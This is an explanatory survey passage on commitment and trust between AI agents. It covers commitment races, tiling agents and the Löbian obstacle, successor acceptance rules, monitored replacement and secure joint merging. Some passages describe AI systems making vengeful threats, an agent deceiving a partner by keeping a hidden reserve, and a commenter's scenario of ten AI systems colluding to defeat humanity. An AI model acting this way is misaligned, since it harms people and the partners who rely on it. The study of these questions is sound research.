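Even a stable plan may contain exceptions. Suppose that when A shows its program, there is a 1% chance that A will later learn that defecting would bring it 500 instead of 5. An updateless agent takes this into account from the start, and its best plan may be to keep the program unless it learns this. If B can read the plan, B expects 2.97 from cooperating, well above the 1 it would get from defecting, and A expects 7.97. If A does learn that defecting would bring 500, it replaces its program without changing its rule or departing from its plan.

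Real agents can't consider every possibility, so their plans can't anticipate everything. An agent that settles its plan early may be bound by a poor guess, but if it waits, others may settle theirs first. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting pressure to commit early in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers "consequentialists", agents that look only at the expected consequences of their options and ignore how those options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and threaten others who will give in. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to those who learn of the commitment before making their own.

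The program game has a race of this kind. One text gives both players 3, and a lopsided one gives one player 4 and the other 1.5. If A irrevocably commits to the text that favours A, B's best reply is to submit the same text. But if each player commits to the text that favours it before learning the other's choice, the texts don't match and both get 1.

Suppose each player can either commit early or wait, and two players who wait each get 3. Against a partner who commits early with probability r, committing early yields 4 − 3r on average and waiting yields 3 − 1.5r, so committing early is better when r is below 2/3. In the equilibrium where each player commits early with probability 2/3, each expects only 2, and 4/9 of encounters end in mutual defection.

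Kokotajlo argues that becoming updateless is like making a large number of commitments at once, which gives agents a reason to do it as soon as possible. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts as bullying any demand for more than the share given by Nash's formula for dividing gains, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's formula, which is also standard. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying.

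One objection is that agents this clever would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that they would weigh their desire to think longer against their desire to influence others, and that the desire for influence would still make them commit too soon. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo points out that a program can make itself vengeful by changing its code, whereas a person can't acquire a lifelong resolve at will.

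Later proposals try to remove the advantage of committing first. In one, a commitment becomes binding only after a mandatory delay, and the agent can then confirm or withdraw it in light of what others have done. This creates a new race over the final decision, which the protocol must also manage. In another, each agent adopts a rule under which the other does best by visibly playing its part in an outcome that is good for both. Early demands then gain nothing, but the agents must have compatible ideas of a good outcome, which Kokotajlo's two AI systems lack.

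The dispute continued in April 2025 with a LessWrong post titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Others doubt that skill at ordinary problems carries over to commitment races, and worry that early AI systems will lock in bad commitments before they understand the danger. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no side worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

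### Partners who never meet

The race is harder to escape when the agents cannot interact at all, for example because they are too far apart to exchange messages. Each then has only a model of how the other decides. Neither can reread the other's program at the moment of action, impose a penalty, monitor the other's machines or appoint a third party. The only safeguard left is stability, meaning that the other's rule continues to lead to the choice the model predicts. Kokotajlo adds that an agent cannot bluff here, because others respond to its reasoning itself, and that it is under constant pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

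The stability that a causal agent gives itself at 11:00 doesn't help in this setting. Under its new rule, it cooperates only with partners whose predictions the rewrite can affect, and the rewrite cannot affect a model held by someone the agent can never reach. Two such agents defect against each other, even if both are stable. Two functional agents with accurate models of each other can cooperate, because each treats the other's model as depending on its own decision.

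## Passing a commitment on to a successor

An agent with a stable decision rule has no reason to break its own commitments, but a successor, meaning a different agent or program, may take over its choices and resources. For example, the agent might hand its affairs to a faster program or move part of its work to another machine. The successor inherits the first agent's promises only if the first agent makes sure of it.

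Suppose A has promised B never to spend a shared fund on itself, as in the earlier example, and B has already acted on that promise. To keep the promise, A must transfer the fund only to a program that will also keep it and will transfer the fund only to programs that do the same. A therefore has to judge a line of successors, most of which do not exist yet.

### Relying on a program one cannot predict

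A could work out everything a simple successor would do, but A often wants a successor because it is more capable than A. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. *Vingean reflection* uses this example to show that trust can rest on something other than prediction, because one could justifiably conclude from the way Deep Blue searched through possible games that it was trying to win.

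Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this kind of reasoning, which they named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a report that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises. They hold that an agent must reason about smarter successors abstractly, since an agent that could predict their actions in detail would already be as smart as they are. A's reasoning may include "every action the successor takes leaves the fund unspent", but not a list of those actions.

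Fallenstein and Soares point out that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not respect this principle. In that model, an agent decides whether to build a successor by working out all the consequences, including everything the successor would then choose. They therefore turned to agents that use formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best available formal model of abstract reasoning.

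### Tiling agents and Löb's theorem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced tiling agents in a 2013 draft paper, which the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next like tiles on a floor.

Let T be the formal system that A uses for its proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action keeps the promise. A is considering a successor, Y, that follows the same rule but looks for its proofs in a system U. A would like to reason as follows:

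1. Y takes an action only if U proves that the action keeps the promise.
2. Whatever U proves about such actions is true.
3. Therefore every action Y takes keeps the promise, and A may hand over the fund.

A can read the first step in Y's code. The second step fails if U is the same system as T. By Löb's theorem, which is also the result behind FairBot's cooperation, T can prove "if X is provable in T, then X is true" only for a sentence X that it can already prove.

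The proof of Löb's theorem assumes that T proves "if X is provable, then X is true". It uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then X is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then T proves "if S is provable, then X is true", because that is what S means. T also proves that S is provable, since it can verify any particular proof. Together these give a proof of X.
2. So if S is provable, X is provable. By the assumption, X is then true.
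3. This conclusion, "if S is provable, then X is true", is S itself, so T has now proved S.
4. S is therefore provable, and by step 2, X is true. All of this reasoning takes place inside T, so T proves X.

A's second step requires T to prove "if this action provably keeps the promise, it does" for every action Y might consider. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action keeps the promise, including spending the fund, and A's proofs would be worthless. A could establish the step for one action at a time by first proving that the action keeps the promise. But A would then have to examine everything Y might do, and it wanted to hand over because it couldn't do that.

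A can complete the argument if U is weaker than T. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can accept a successor that uses T₂, which can accept one that uses T₁, which can accept one that uses T₀. That last agent then holds the fund and can't approve another agent that uses T₀. Starting with a stronger theory in this sequence allows more successors, but still only finitely many, and each can prove fewer actions safe than the one before it. An agent that insists on proof must eventually keep the fund itself or pass it to a successor too weak to manage it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

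The same obstacle arises in logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, identifies four conditions that produce Löb's theorem in these logics: the agent can consider self-referential sentences like S, it knows whatever follows directly from what it knows, it knows the theorems of its logic, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it. The most widely used logics of knowledge meet the last three conditions and also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If sentences like S were added, the agent would know every sentence, true or false, so Ahrenbach concludes that these logics must drop one of their axioms and offers two replacements.

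Defenders of the standard logics can deny that the agents they model consider such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people do, and that game theorists already rely on self-reference when they define common knowledge of a fact as the fact together with everyone's knowledge that it is common knowledge. This reply is weaker than it looks, because that definition involves a milder form of self-reference than S, which is a sentence about what would follow if S itself were provable. Adding common knowledge to the standard logics leaves them consistent.

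### What the remedies give up

The obstacle affects even a successor that has no power to act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same formal system. When the assistant reports a proof that an action is permissible, the report establishes only that a proof exists. The machine must still fetch the proof and check it line by line before acting, even though it can infer in advance that the check will succeed. A simple remedy is to program the machine to treat the existence of such a proof as permission.

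This remedy fails for promises with no end date. A might prove that for each day n there is a proof that Y leaves the fund unspent on day n, but be unable to prove that Y leaves it unspent on every day. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some formal system could always infer the second statement from the first. Weaver proves that no consistent system containing ordinary arithmetic can. Such a system can prove that, for each n, the statement "n does not encode a proof that 0 = 1" is provable, because either a finite check confirms the statement, or n does encode such a proof and the system is inconsistent and proves everything. If the system could then infer that no n encodes a proof that 0 = 1, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

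Weaver's own solution adds a notion of assertibility, meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all of its theorems are assertible, and an agent using it treats "X is assertible" as permitting whatever X would permit. In return, the system gives up the inference from "X is assertible" to X and the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

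Weaver extends assertibility to successors that act on their own by giving it degrees, where degree 2 means "it is assertible that it is assertible", and so on. Each agent acts only if it can prove that its goal is assertible to some degree, and each successor works to a degree one lower than its predecessor's. A predecessor that can prove its successor's actions meet the lower degree can add one more "it is assertible that" and so meet its own. In an endless chain, the degrees would have to fall forever, which ordinary whole numbers can't do, so Weaver introduces symbols for numbers with no definite value, a step he concedes is nonstandard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless chains in which no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level, and Weaver considers those nonstandard too. In Weaver's system, A proves only that keeping the promise is assertible to an unspecified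 degree, which is less than B hoped for.

Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. Demski and colleagues try to show this for updateless agents. Their theorem respects the Vingean principle, meaning the agent need not know what its later self will do, only that it will take whichever action its decision rule picks as best. Under several assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify its later self.

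The assumptions are demanding. Each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They regard this as almost a violation of the principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the accuracy requirement slightly by showing that an error in the estimate carries over to the conclusion without growing. An agent whose estimate might be wrong by 0.1 could therefore prefer a modification by as much as 0.1. This preference disappears only if the errors for all modifications alike shrink to zero as the agent learns.

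A more practical remedy is to keep part of the agent fixed. Weaver suggests letting the new program think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every modification a system makes to itself should carry a proof, so that others can still prove things about the system as a whole. If the program that checks the proofs never changes, A doesn't need to prove that the checker is trustworthy, because the checker will keep running regardless. The obstacle returns only if a modification would replace the checker.

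*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that keeps its trained AI model fixed and may change only the surrounding software and a small component that steers the model. It accepts a change only with a certificate that others can audit, and the certificates count against a fixed budget for errors. Without such a budget, errors accumulate as an imperfect agent keeps rewriting itself. If each handover has a 90% chance of preserving a promise, the chance that the promise still holds falls below the 1/3 that B needs at the eleventh handover. A budget avoids this if each change may use only half of what remains. Starting from 5%, the allowances are 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and their sum never reaches 5%. The drawback is that the system can only select among behaviours that the fixed model already produces.

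*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) is sceptical of relying on proof at all. It points out that AI's recent successes came from abandoning logic for statistical learning, which Fallenstein and Soares had accepted. It also dismisses logical certainty as "an illusion", because an agent that relies on proofs must still assume how probable different environments are. A proof about a successor therefore covers only the circumstances its premises describe. For example, a proof that Y never spends the fund may assume that nobody else can write to Y's memory.

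### Programs that accept or refuse a successor

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, reduced the problem to a small model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of a program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. In the fund example, answering yes to chocolate corresponds to leaving the fund unspent.

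Slepnev lets X consult an oracle that determines which sentences are provable in PA, so X doesn't have to find proofs itself. All the programs below answer yes to chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept.

| X accepts Y if | Does X accept itself? | Is X a winner? |
|---|---|---|
| never | No | Yes |
| Y's code is identical to X's | Yes | Yes |
| PA proves that Y is a winner | No | Yes |
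| PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | Yes |

The first two rules are safe but nearly useless, since a program that accepts only copies would refuse a version of itself with a single bug fixed. The third rule is the tiling agent's original rule, and a program that follows it refuses its own copy. Suppose a program N answers no to chocolate. PA proves that N is a loser. If PA also proved that the program following the third rule is a winner, it would prove that this program never accepts N, and so that PA contains no proof that N is a winner. An inconsistent system proves everything, so PA would have proved its own consistency.

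The fourth rule uses the trick that lets two FairBots cooperate. It requires only that Y be as good as X, so X accepts Y if PA proves Q, the sentence "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, because Q is trivially provable when Y is X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Unfortunately, it also accepts every loser.

1. X accepts Y exactly when PA proves Q.
2. A winner accepts only winners. So if X accepts Y, then Q is true.
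3. PA can follow both steps, so it proves "if Q is provable, then Q is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, and X accepts Y.

The argument does not depend on what Y does, so X accepts everything, including N. This makes X a loser, so Q is true only because its condition is false.

The fifth rule repairs this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it answers no to chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that answers no, and so on, so a step is a handover, not a unit of computing time. X accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't either. Löb's theorem no longer makes X accept every program. If X accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n − 1 steps, but the rule requires n, so PA can't use "X accepts Y" to prove the sentence the rule requires.

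Slepnev proves by induction that X is a winner. X answers yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA's theorems are true, any Y that X accepts can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then Y can't lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on. PA can't prove that X is a winner, for the same reason as with the third rule. X accepts its copy without proving that either is safe, because it requires only that the successor be no closer to losing than X is.

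The proof works because every loser loses after a definite number of steps. Similarly, a promise never to spend the fund can only be broken by a particular act. But if the promise is to repay B some day, each successor could leave the repayment to the next without any of them breaking the promise. Weaver's chain of agents has the same weakness, because each agent must know that its successor will act in some way, but activating another agent counts as acting.

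Wei Dai suggested another rule to Slepnev by email: X accepts Y if PA proves that Y answers yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would also accept. If PA's theorems are true, X would have accepted every later program itself, so all of them answer yes. Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Dai's rejects. Under Dai's rule, successors can be more selective than X but never more permissive, so a partner who reads X's code has seen the rule that limits every later program.

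### Are successors and strangers the same problem?

In *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), Slepnev argued that accepting a successor and cooperating with another player are the same problem. In both cases, an agent needs another program's actions to serve its own goals, but it can't fully understand a program as complex as itself. The rules for accepting successors in his model correspond to strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Refusing every successor corresponds to defecting, accepting only copies corresponds to cooperating only with copies, and accepting provable winners corresponds to simulating the opponent. Slepnev suggested that an agent might as well use the same code to evaluate changes to itself and to play against others. If he is right, a solution to either problem would also solve the other, and neither can be much easier than the other.

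A commenter objected that an agent knows the goals of what it builds, while a stranger can send fake source code. Another agreed that a builder has an advantage, since it can build the successor inside a virtual machine and watch everything that happens there. Others replied that seeing inside is not enough, since parents have at best a hazy idea of their children's goals and, by Löb's theorem, an agent can be sure only of the behaviour of agents less powerful than itself.

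The objection and the replies address different questions. One is whether the code A reads is the code that will run, which a builder is far better placed to judge than a stranger. The other is what the code will do, where the Löbian obstacle affects builder and stranger alike. Slepnev's claim of equivalence is plausible only for the second question. Forgery belongs to the first, and Slepnev suggested that two agents could deal with it by building a joint successor in a place both can watch.

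Even for the second question, accepting a successor differs from cooperating with another player in his model. When two FairBots prove that they will both cooperate, the proof itself makes them cooperate. In the successor problem, a proof that X may accept Y leads X to accept Y but doesn't make Y any safer. This is why the naive rule fails with successors, although the same kind of reasoning succeeds between players.

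The two problems also involve different kinds of trust. Demski and colleagues define trusting another agent as being content to leave it unmodified, and they extend this notion to separate agents such as a person and an AI system. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma would modify its partner if it could. If A shows the copy-matching program, B gets 3, but B would get 5 by changing A's program to cooperate unconditionally and then defecting. B can therefore rely on A's program without trusting it in this sense. A's successor is supposed to want what A wants, so A has no such reason to alter it.

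### What the partner can rely on

A and B may judge A's successor by different criteria. Once B has cooperated, a successor gets 5 by defecting and 3 by keeping the promise. If A accepts whichever successor provably brings it the higher payoff, it will choose one that defects. A tiling agent passes on whatever criterion it uses, so B benefits only if that criterion includes keeping the promise. A functional agent that expects B to predict it well would include this, but a causal agent that chooses its successor after B has acted would not. The same is true when these agents replace their own programs.

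If the acceptance rule is part of the program that B inspected, B may never need to see a successor or a proof. Suppose A's program transfers the fund only by Slepnev's repaired rule. If B believes that PA's theorems are true, B can check the step-by-step argument once for every later handover, including handovers to programs that nobody has written yet. PA alone can't prove that A's program is a winner, so B has to assume slightly more than the program uses, though most people would consider the truth of PA's theorems a small assumption. The larger assumption is that the program will still control the fund at the handover, since A's owner could transfer the fund directly to a successor that was never tested.

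If B hasn't seen the rule, or doubts that A followed it, A can send B the successor's code along with the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical and usually much easier than finding one. B, or someone B trusts, has to check it, because A's report that it has found a proof is only as reliable as A. B must also check that the statement A proved expresses the promise A made, and that the proof's premises describe the machine the successor will use. Finally, B has to establish that the successor is running this code.

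A may not want to send the successor's code, because it could reveal A's plans or bargaining limits. A program that adapts to everyone who reads it might use that information against A. If A withholds the code, A has a proof that satisfies A, but B has only A's word. Unless B can inspect the successor, or inspected the acceptance rule and knows that it ran, B must estimate how likely it is that the commitment survived.

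## Rebuilding or merging agents under joint supervision

B cannot easily establish what an existing machine is running, because A may have tampered with the instruments B has to trust. Tim Freeman proposed that B instead watch the construction of a new machine, which then replaces A.

### Freeman's monitored replacement

Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs a program S. Freeman's procedure is as follows:

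1. A consents to being replaced by a new machine that will run S.
2. A and B monitor the building of the machine together, and each checks that it runs S.
3. A gives all its resources to the new machine and shuts down.

B never has to find out what code A was running. A may have lied about it, but that code no longer controls anything. If B also has to prove its code, they repeat the procedure with the roles swapped.

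There is still a gap between inspection and action, but the old A is no longer there to act during it. B therefore has to read S, including any instructions in S for rewriting itself or handing over to a successor, but doesn't have to judge whether A is trustworthy, resolute or a functional agent. The procedure doesn't stop A's owner from replacing S later if the owner can still write to the new machine, so B has to make sure that the owner loses access too.

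Freeman's procedure works only if B takes part, so B can protect itself by refusing to watch. In a related discussion, Wei Dai considered a device that lets A prove its source code whether or not B agrees to receive the proof. With it, A could win a commitment race by being the first to prove that it accepts only a lopsided deal. Another participant replied that only a causal agent has to give in.

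### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AI systems to cooperation between two corporations. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm don't fully share its owners' aims. AI systems could merge by building a new system and giving it everything they have. They would avoid continuing agency costs because they would need to check the new system's goals only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying the code of a system that already exists.

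If this is right, a society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves might all adopt a common goal, with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, since no third party would remain.

In 2009, Dai combined the idea with Freeman's procedure, which doesn't need a third party. The only change is that in the last step, B also gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down. The machine runs a program that A and B have agreed on and makes all later decisions for both. Dai named the underlying technology secure joint construction.

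A merger could also prevent alliances from breaking up. One commenter in a later discussion imagines ten AI systems that agree to defeat humanity, divide the spoils and never betray each other. Nine of them then agree to turn on the tenth, and the betrayals continue from there. If the ten had merged, no separate members would be left to form the next alliance.

### Dai's construction service

Slepnev asked Dai for a model precise enough to program, with two small programs that would merge in it. Dai replied with a simple game:

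1. Each player sends a string to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as the machine's program.
3. Each player may transfer its resources to the machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let M be a program that cooperates if every player submitted M and transferred its resources, and defects otherwise. If both players submit M, the service builds one machine. If both then transfer their resources, the machine cooperates on behalf of both, and each gets 3. The table shows A's options when B submits M and transfers.

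| What A does | What M does for B | A's highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Submits M and transfers | Cooperates | 3 |
| Submits M and keeps its own move | Defects | 1 |
| Submits another program, whether or not it transfers | Defects | 1 |

A and B each do best by submitting M and transferring, so this is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in the program game.

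In this game, neither player can switch programs after an inspection, because the service builds the machine directly from the submitted string and a player who has transferred has no further moves. But whether both players transferred must be settled before M moves, so the service must set a deadline for transfers.

### A reserve that can still move

The equilibrium holds only if each player transfers everything it can act with. Suppose A transfers everything B knows about but keeps a hidden reserve, such as a second machine, that can still make A's move. M finds that both players have transferred and cooperates for B, while the reserve defects for A. A gets 5 instead of 3, and B gets 0. If both players keep such reserves, both defect and get 1 each, as in the original dilemma.

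B can see everything that goes into the new machine, but not what A has kept out of it. To know that, B would have to know A's total resources, as with unshown parallel programs. A commenter on Dai's proposal adds that B must be able to trust everyone who owes some allegiance to A, since an ally could act for A after A has shut down. If B can't check any of this, the trust condition applies again, and B should merge only if the chance that A's transfer is complete is at least 1/3.

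A merger does give B one new protection. In the staged game, B's program had to detect a replacement before it acted, but the joint machine, M, can also respond afterward because it holds the resources that A did transfer. Suppose M is written to spend these on B's goals if it detects that a reserve has defected. If this lowers A's payoff by k, and M detects the reserve with probability d, A expects 5 − dk from keeping a reserve, which is no more than 3 when dk is at least 2. If k is 4, a detection probability of 1/2 is enough.

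A could bribe a third party to waive a deposit, but M will not accept a bribe unless its program allows it, and B has read the program. This protection weakens as A's hidden reserve grows. If A has hidden most of its resources, M holds little that A would mind losing, and k may be below 2, in which case even certain discovery would not deter A.

### What the joint machine should pursue

The players also need to agree on a program. Dai originally suggested in 2008 that the joint machine maximise a weighted average of the two agents' utility functions. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) described two cases in which agents would refuse to merge on these terms.

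In one case, an AI system wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Each gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, they fight a destructive war or each convert half.

Suppose a joint machine could reach the staple goal with probability 96% and the paperclip goal with probability 94%. If it weights the two goals equally, pursuing staples is worth 0.96 to it, pursuing paperclips 0.94, and tossing a coin to choose between them 0.95, so it will always make staples. The paperclip maker foresees this and refuses to merge, although it would probably accept the coin toss, which would give the staple maker a 48% chance of reaching its goal and the paperclip maker a 47% chance.

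No agent that maximises expected utility can value a lottery over two outcomes more than the better of the two, but a fair merger may require the merged agent to do so.

In the other case, the agents disagree about facts. They find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Both value the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each values an attempt with its own combination at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the alternative. A joint machine that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45%. It would value an attempt at only 1.35, so it would leave the safe closed. Both agents expect to do better separately, so they don't merge.

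Dai concluded that two agents who are rational by the standard theory may refuse to merge into a machine that is also rational by that theory, but agree to merge into one that is not. By 2009, he had replaced weighted averages with cooperative game theory, which assumes that agreements are binding. He preferred it because its solutions give every agent a sufficient reason to join.

### The merger game and the program game

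Dai conjectured that merging allows agents exactly the same cooperation as reading each other's source code. He argued that agents that know each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision algorithm, and that the machines running it could then count as a single machine spread over several places. Benja Fallenstein and Slepnev made the conjecture precise for two players by comparing two games built from the same ordinary game.

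The code-swapping game is Tennenholtz's program game. In the merger game, each player submits a joint plan, which specifies what both players will do, and a fallback strategy for itself. The players carry out the joint plan if both submitted the same one, and otherwise each plays its fallback.

Fallenstein and Slepnev's result concerns each player's security level, the highest average payoff the player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is 1. If the players can use a shared source of chance, both games support exactly the outcomes that give each player at least its security level. The proof has three steps:

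1. No equilibrium of either game can give a player less than its security level. Such a player would do better to opt out and play the strategy that guarantees that level. In the code-swapping game, it can submit a program that ignores its opponent. In the merger game, it can name a plan that the other player hasn't named and use the guaranteeing strategy as its fallback.
2. In the merger game, both players name the desired plan, and each chooses a fallback that holds the other to its security level. A player who names a different plan therefore gets no more than that level and gains nothing. The plan can include a coin toss, because a single machine makes both moves.
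3. In the code-swapping game, both players submit the program from the proof of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Fallenstein found a way for two such programs to toss a coin together when the plan requires it.

Fallenstein's method lets each player attach a number to its program. To decide fairly between staples and paperclips, each attaches 0 or 1 at random. The programs add the numbers and choose staples if the sum is even or paperclips if it is odd. If A picks its number at random, the two results are equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't gain by choosing a particular number. If each player tossed its own coin instead, the two would back the same goal only half the time. With a larger range of numbers, the programs can produce other odds.

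Dai pointed out that the players have to submit their numbers simultaneously. If B sees that A has attached 0, B can pick whichever number gives the result it wants. This repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because B chooses after reading A's program. Dai suggested that the players would need a cryptographic method. For example, A could first send a hash of its number combined with some random text, then reveal the number and the text only after B has answered.

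Randomisation also affects how low each player can hold the other's payoff. Suppose each player shows one side of a coin, and A wins 1 from B if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Without randomising, A loses 1 if B can respond to A's choice and wins 1 if A can respond to B's. Fallenstein's first version of the result excluded randomising and left open what happens to outcomes between those two levels. If the players can randomise, each can guarantee an average of 0, so the two levels coincide.

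In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, shared randomness adds no new average payoffs, because the players can already reach every possible average by randomising separately. The set of outcomes is the same as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. The players still have to choose one of these outcomes. When a commenter objected that Dai was assuming agreements without explaining how the agents reach them, Dai replied that he was trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

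### Who transfers first

The merger game assumes that matching plans take effect. In practice, the players must first hand over their resources, and they can't do this at exactly the same moment. Suppose A transfers first, and the joint machine cooperates for anyone who has transferred. B can then keep its resources and defect, leaving A with 0.

Dai's solution is a fallback clause in the joint machine's program. If only one agent transfers its resources, the machine acts as that agent would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both have transferred. In the example, the machine defects if B keeps its resources, so both get 1, which is what they would have had without a merger. B gets 3 by transferring, so it has no reason to keep its resources, and A loses nothing by going first.

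The clause about acting as A would have acted is simple in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it just means defecting. In a richer setting, the machine would have to contain enough of A's decision procedure to act as A would have. B would see this procedure while checking the machine, even if the merger then failed.

A commenter suggested that the players could transfer their resources visibly and in small portions instead. If they alternate and each gives a tenth at a time, neither is ever more than a tenth ahead. Another commenter replied that each player would still risk losing something, and that if they could remove the risk entirely, they could transfer everything at once. The same commenter expected some resources, such as privileges granted by outsiders, to be indivisible. Whoever hands over the last portion also has a reason to keep it, since they receive nothing further in return.

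A similar clause can work for more than two agents. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a group that agrees on a trusted leader or process. The process starts in view of everyone, checks the situation in a way everyone trusts, and acts only if it verifies that acting will cause the group to cooperate. All the members can then watch the decision being made in one place, instead of each having to reason about everyone else.

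### One new machine or two

The commenter who doubted gradual transfer also argued that A and B don't need to merge, because each could be replaced separately under supervision. Each new machine would be nearly the same as the old agent, but with an added contract that takes effect only once the other agent has been replaced too. The agent that went first would lose nothing, since it would go on acting as before until the other followed. The commenter considered this equivalent to a merger.

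Dai thought it was easier to see how the transfer could be made free of risk in the centralised version, because two separate machines have to coordinate, and each has to confirm that the other is treating the contract as active. Suppose a trusted device tells both players that their code has passed the check, but B blocks the message to its own machine. A's machine then cooperates, while B's machine treats A as a defector. If A's machine waits for a confirmation, B can interfere with that too. This is the two generals problem in computer science, in which two armies that have to attack together can't become certain of each other's plans because their messengers may be captured.

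Dai sketched a partial remedy. The two machines take turns sending each other a 0 or a 1 through an encrypted channel that the players can cut but not read. Each machine chooses at random, except that the number of 1s it has sent may never exceed the number it has received by more than one. A machine treats its partner as a cooperator only if it receives N ones before a deadline. To cheat, B has to cut the channel after A's machine has received its Nth 1 but before B's own machine has. B can't read the messages, so it has to guess when to cut the channel, and its chance of guessing correctly approaches zero as N grows. A joint machine doesn't need this protocol, because one program keeps the only record of who has transferred.

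Two machines can also start to behave differently after the contract has taken effect. The learning program described earlier starts to defect once two defections have brought its stored number down to zero. If A and B are both replaced by machines running this program, and A's machine then meets two defectors, it will defect against B's machine, even though their source code is still identical. A single joint machine avoids this because it has only one such number. Dai accepted that agents might prefer a merged machine spread over several places, and expected them to solve the resulting problems themselves, such as recognising each other and reaching consensus.

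A merged machine may have to be spread out if the agents are far apart. If A and B are ten light years apart, a question and its answer take twenty years, so a machine at one location can't run affairs at the other. Building the machine is also difficult because at least one agent has to travel or send a representative to watch. An agent that sends a representative must be able to rely on it, which raises the problem of trusting a successor. Dai agreed with a commenter that distance could make the procedure infeasible, and said he was assuming that the necessary technology exists.

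### Does joint construction only move the trust problem?

A sceptic of this approach argued that two agents about to merge already form a single process spread over two machines, so merging is just an event within that process and it isn't clear what it gains. Dai asked the sceptic to imagine two people who program a robot together, hand it their assets and then die. Either person can back out until they hand over the assets, but after that neither can, and the robot follows the program they agreed on. A merger between machines likewise removes the agents' ability to stop cooperating, though it gives them no new reason to cooperate.

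With joint construction, B no longer has to predict what A will decide in the gap, which is difficult if A is more capable than B. B instead has to trust the components and tools that go into the new machine. If A supplied the processor, B may see S being loaded onto it without knowing that the processor also contains a second program. The players could buy parts from someone with no interest in the outcome, or each make half of them and check the other's half. B can often settle doubts about the parts by opening and testing a sample, which it can't do with a decision A hasn't yet made.

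The procedure also can't be undone. Dai's fallback clause protects the players until both have transferred, but after that nobody is left outside the machine to correct a mistake in the agreed program. The players could include a rule for corrections, but each would have to check that the other's agents could not use it to change the deal.

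## Having someone or something else run the code

In a supervised merger, the old agents shut down. They could instead carry on and give up only the power to make a particular move, or to change the program that makes it. Something outside the agent then holds that power, and B has to find out who runs it and who could still change it. Researchers have proposed four kinds of device:

| Device | Who runs it | Who could still change it | What it fixes |
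|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A third party | The third party | The player's move, once the player signs up |
| Smart contract | A network of computers | Anyone whom its own text gives that power, and the network as a whole | The program, once its owner publishes it |
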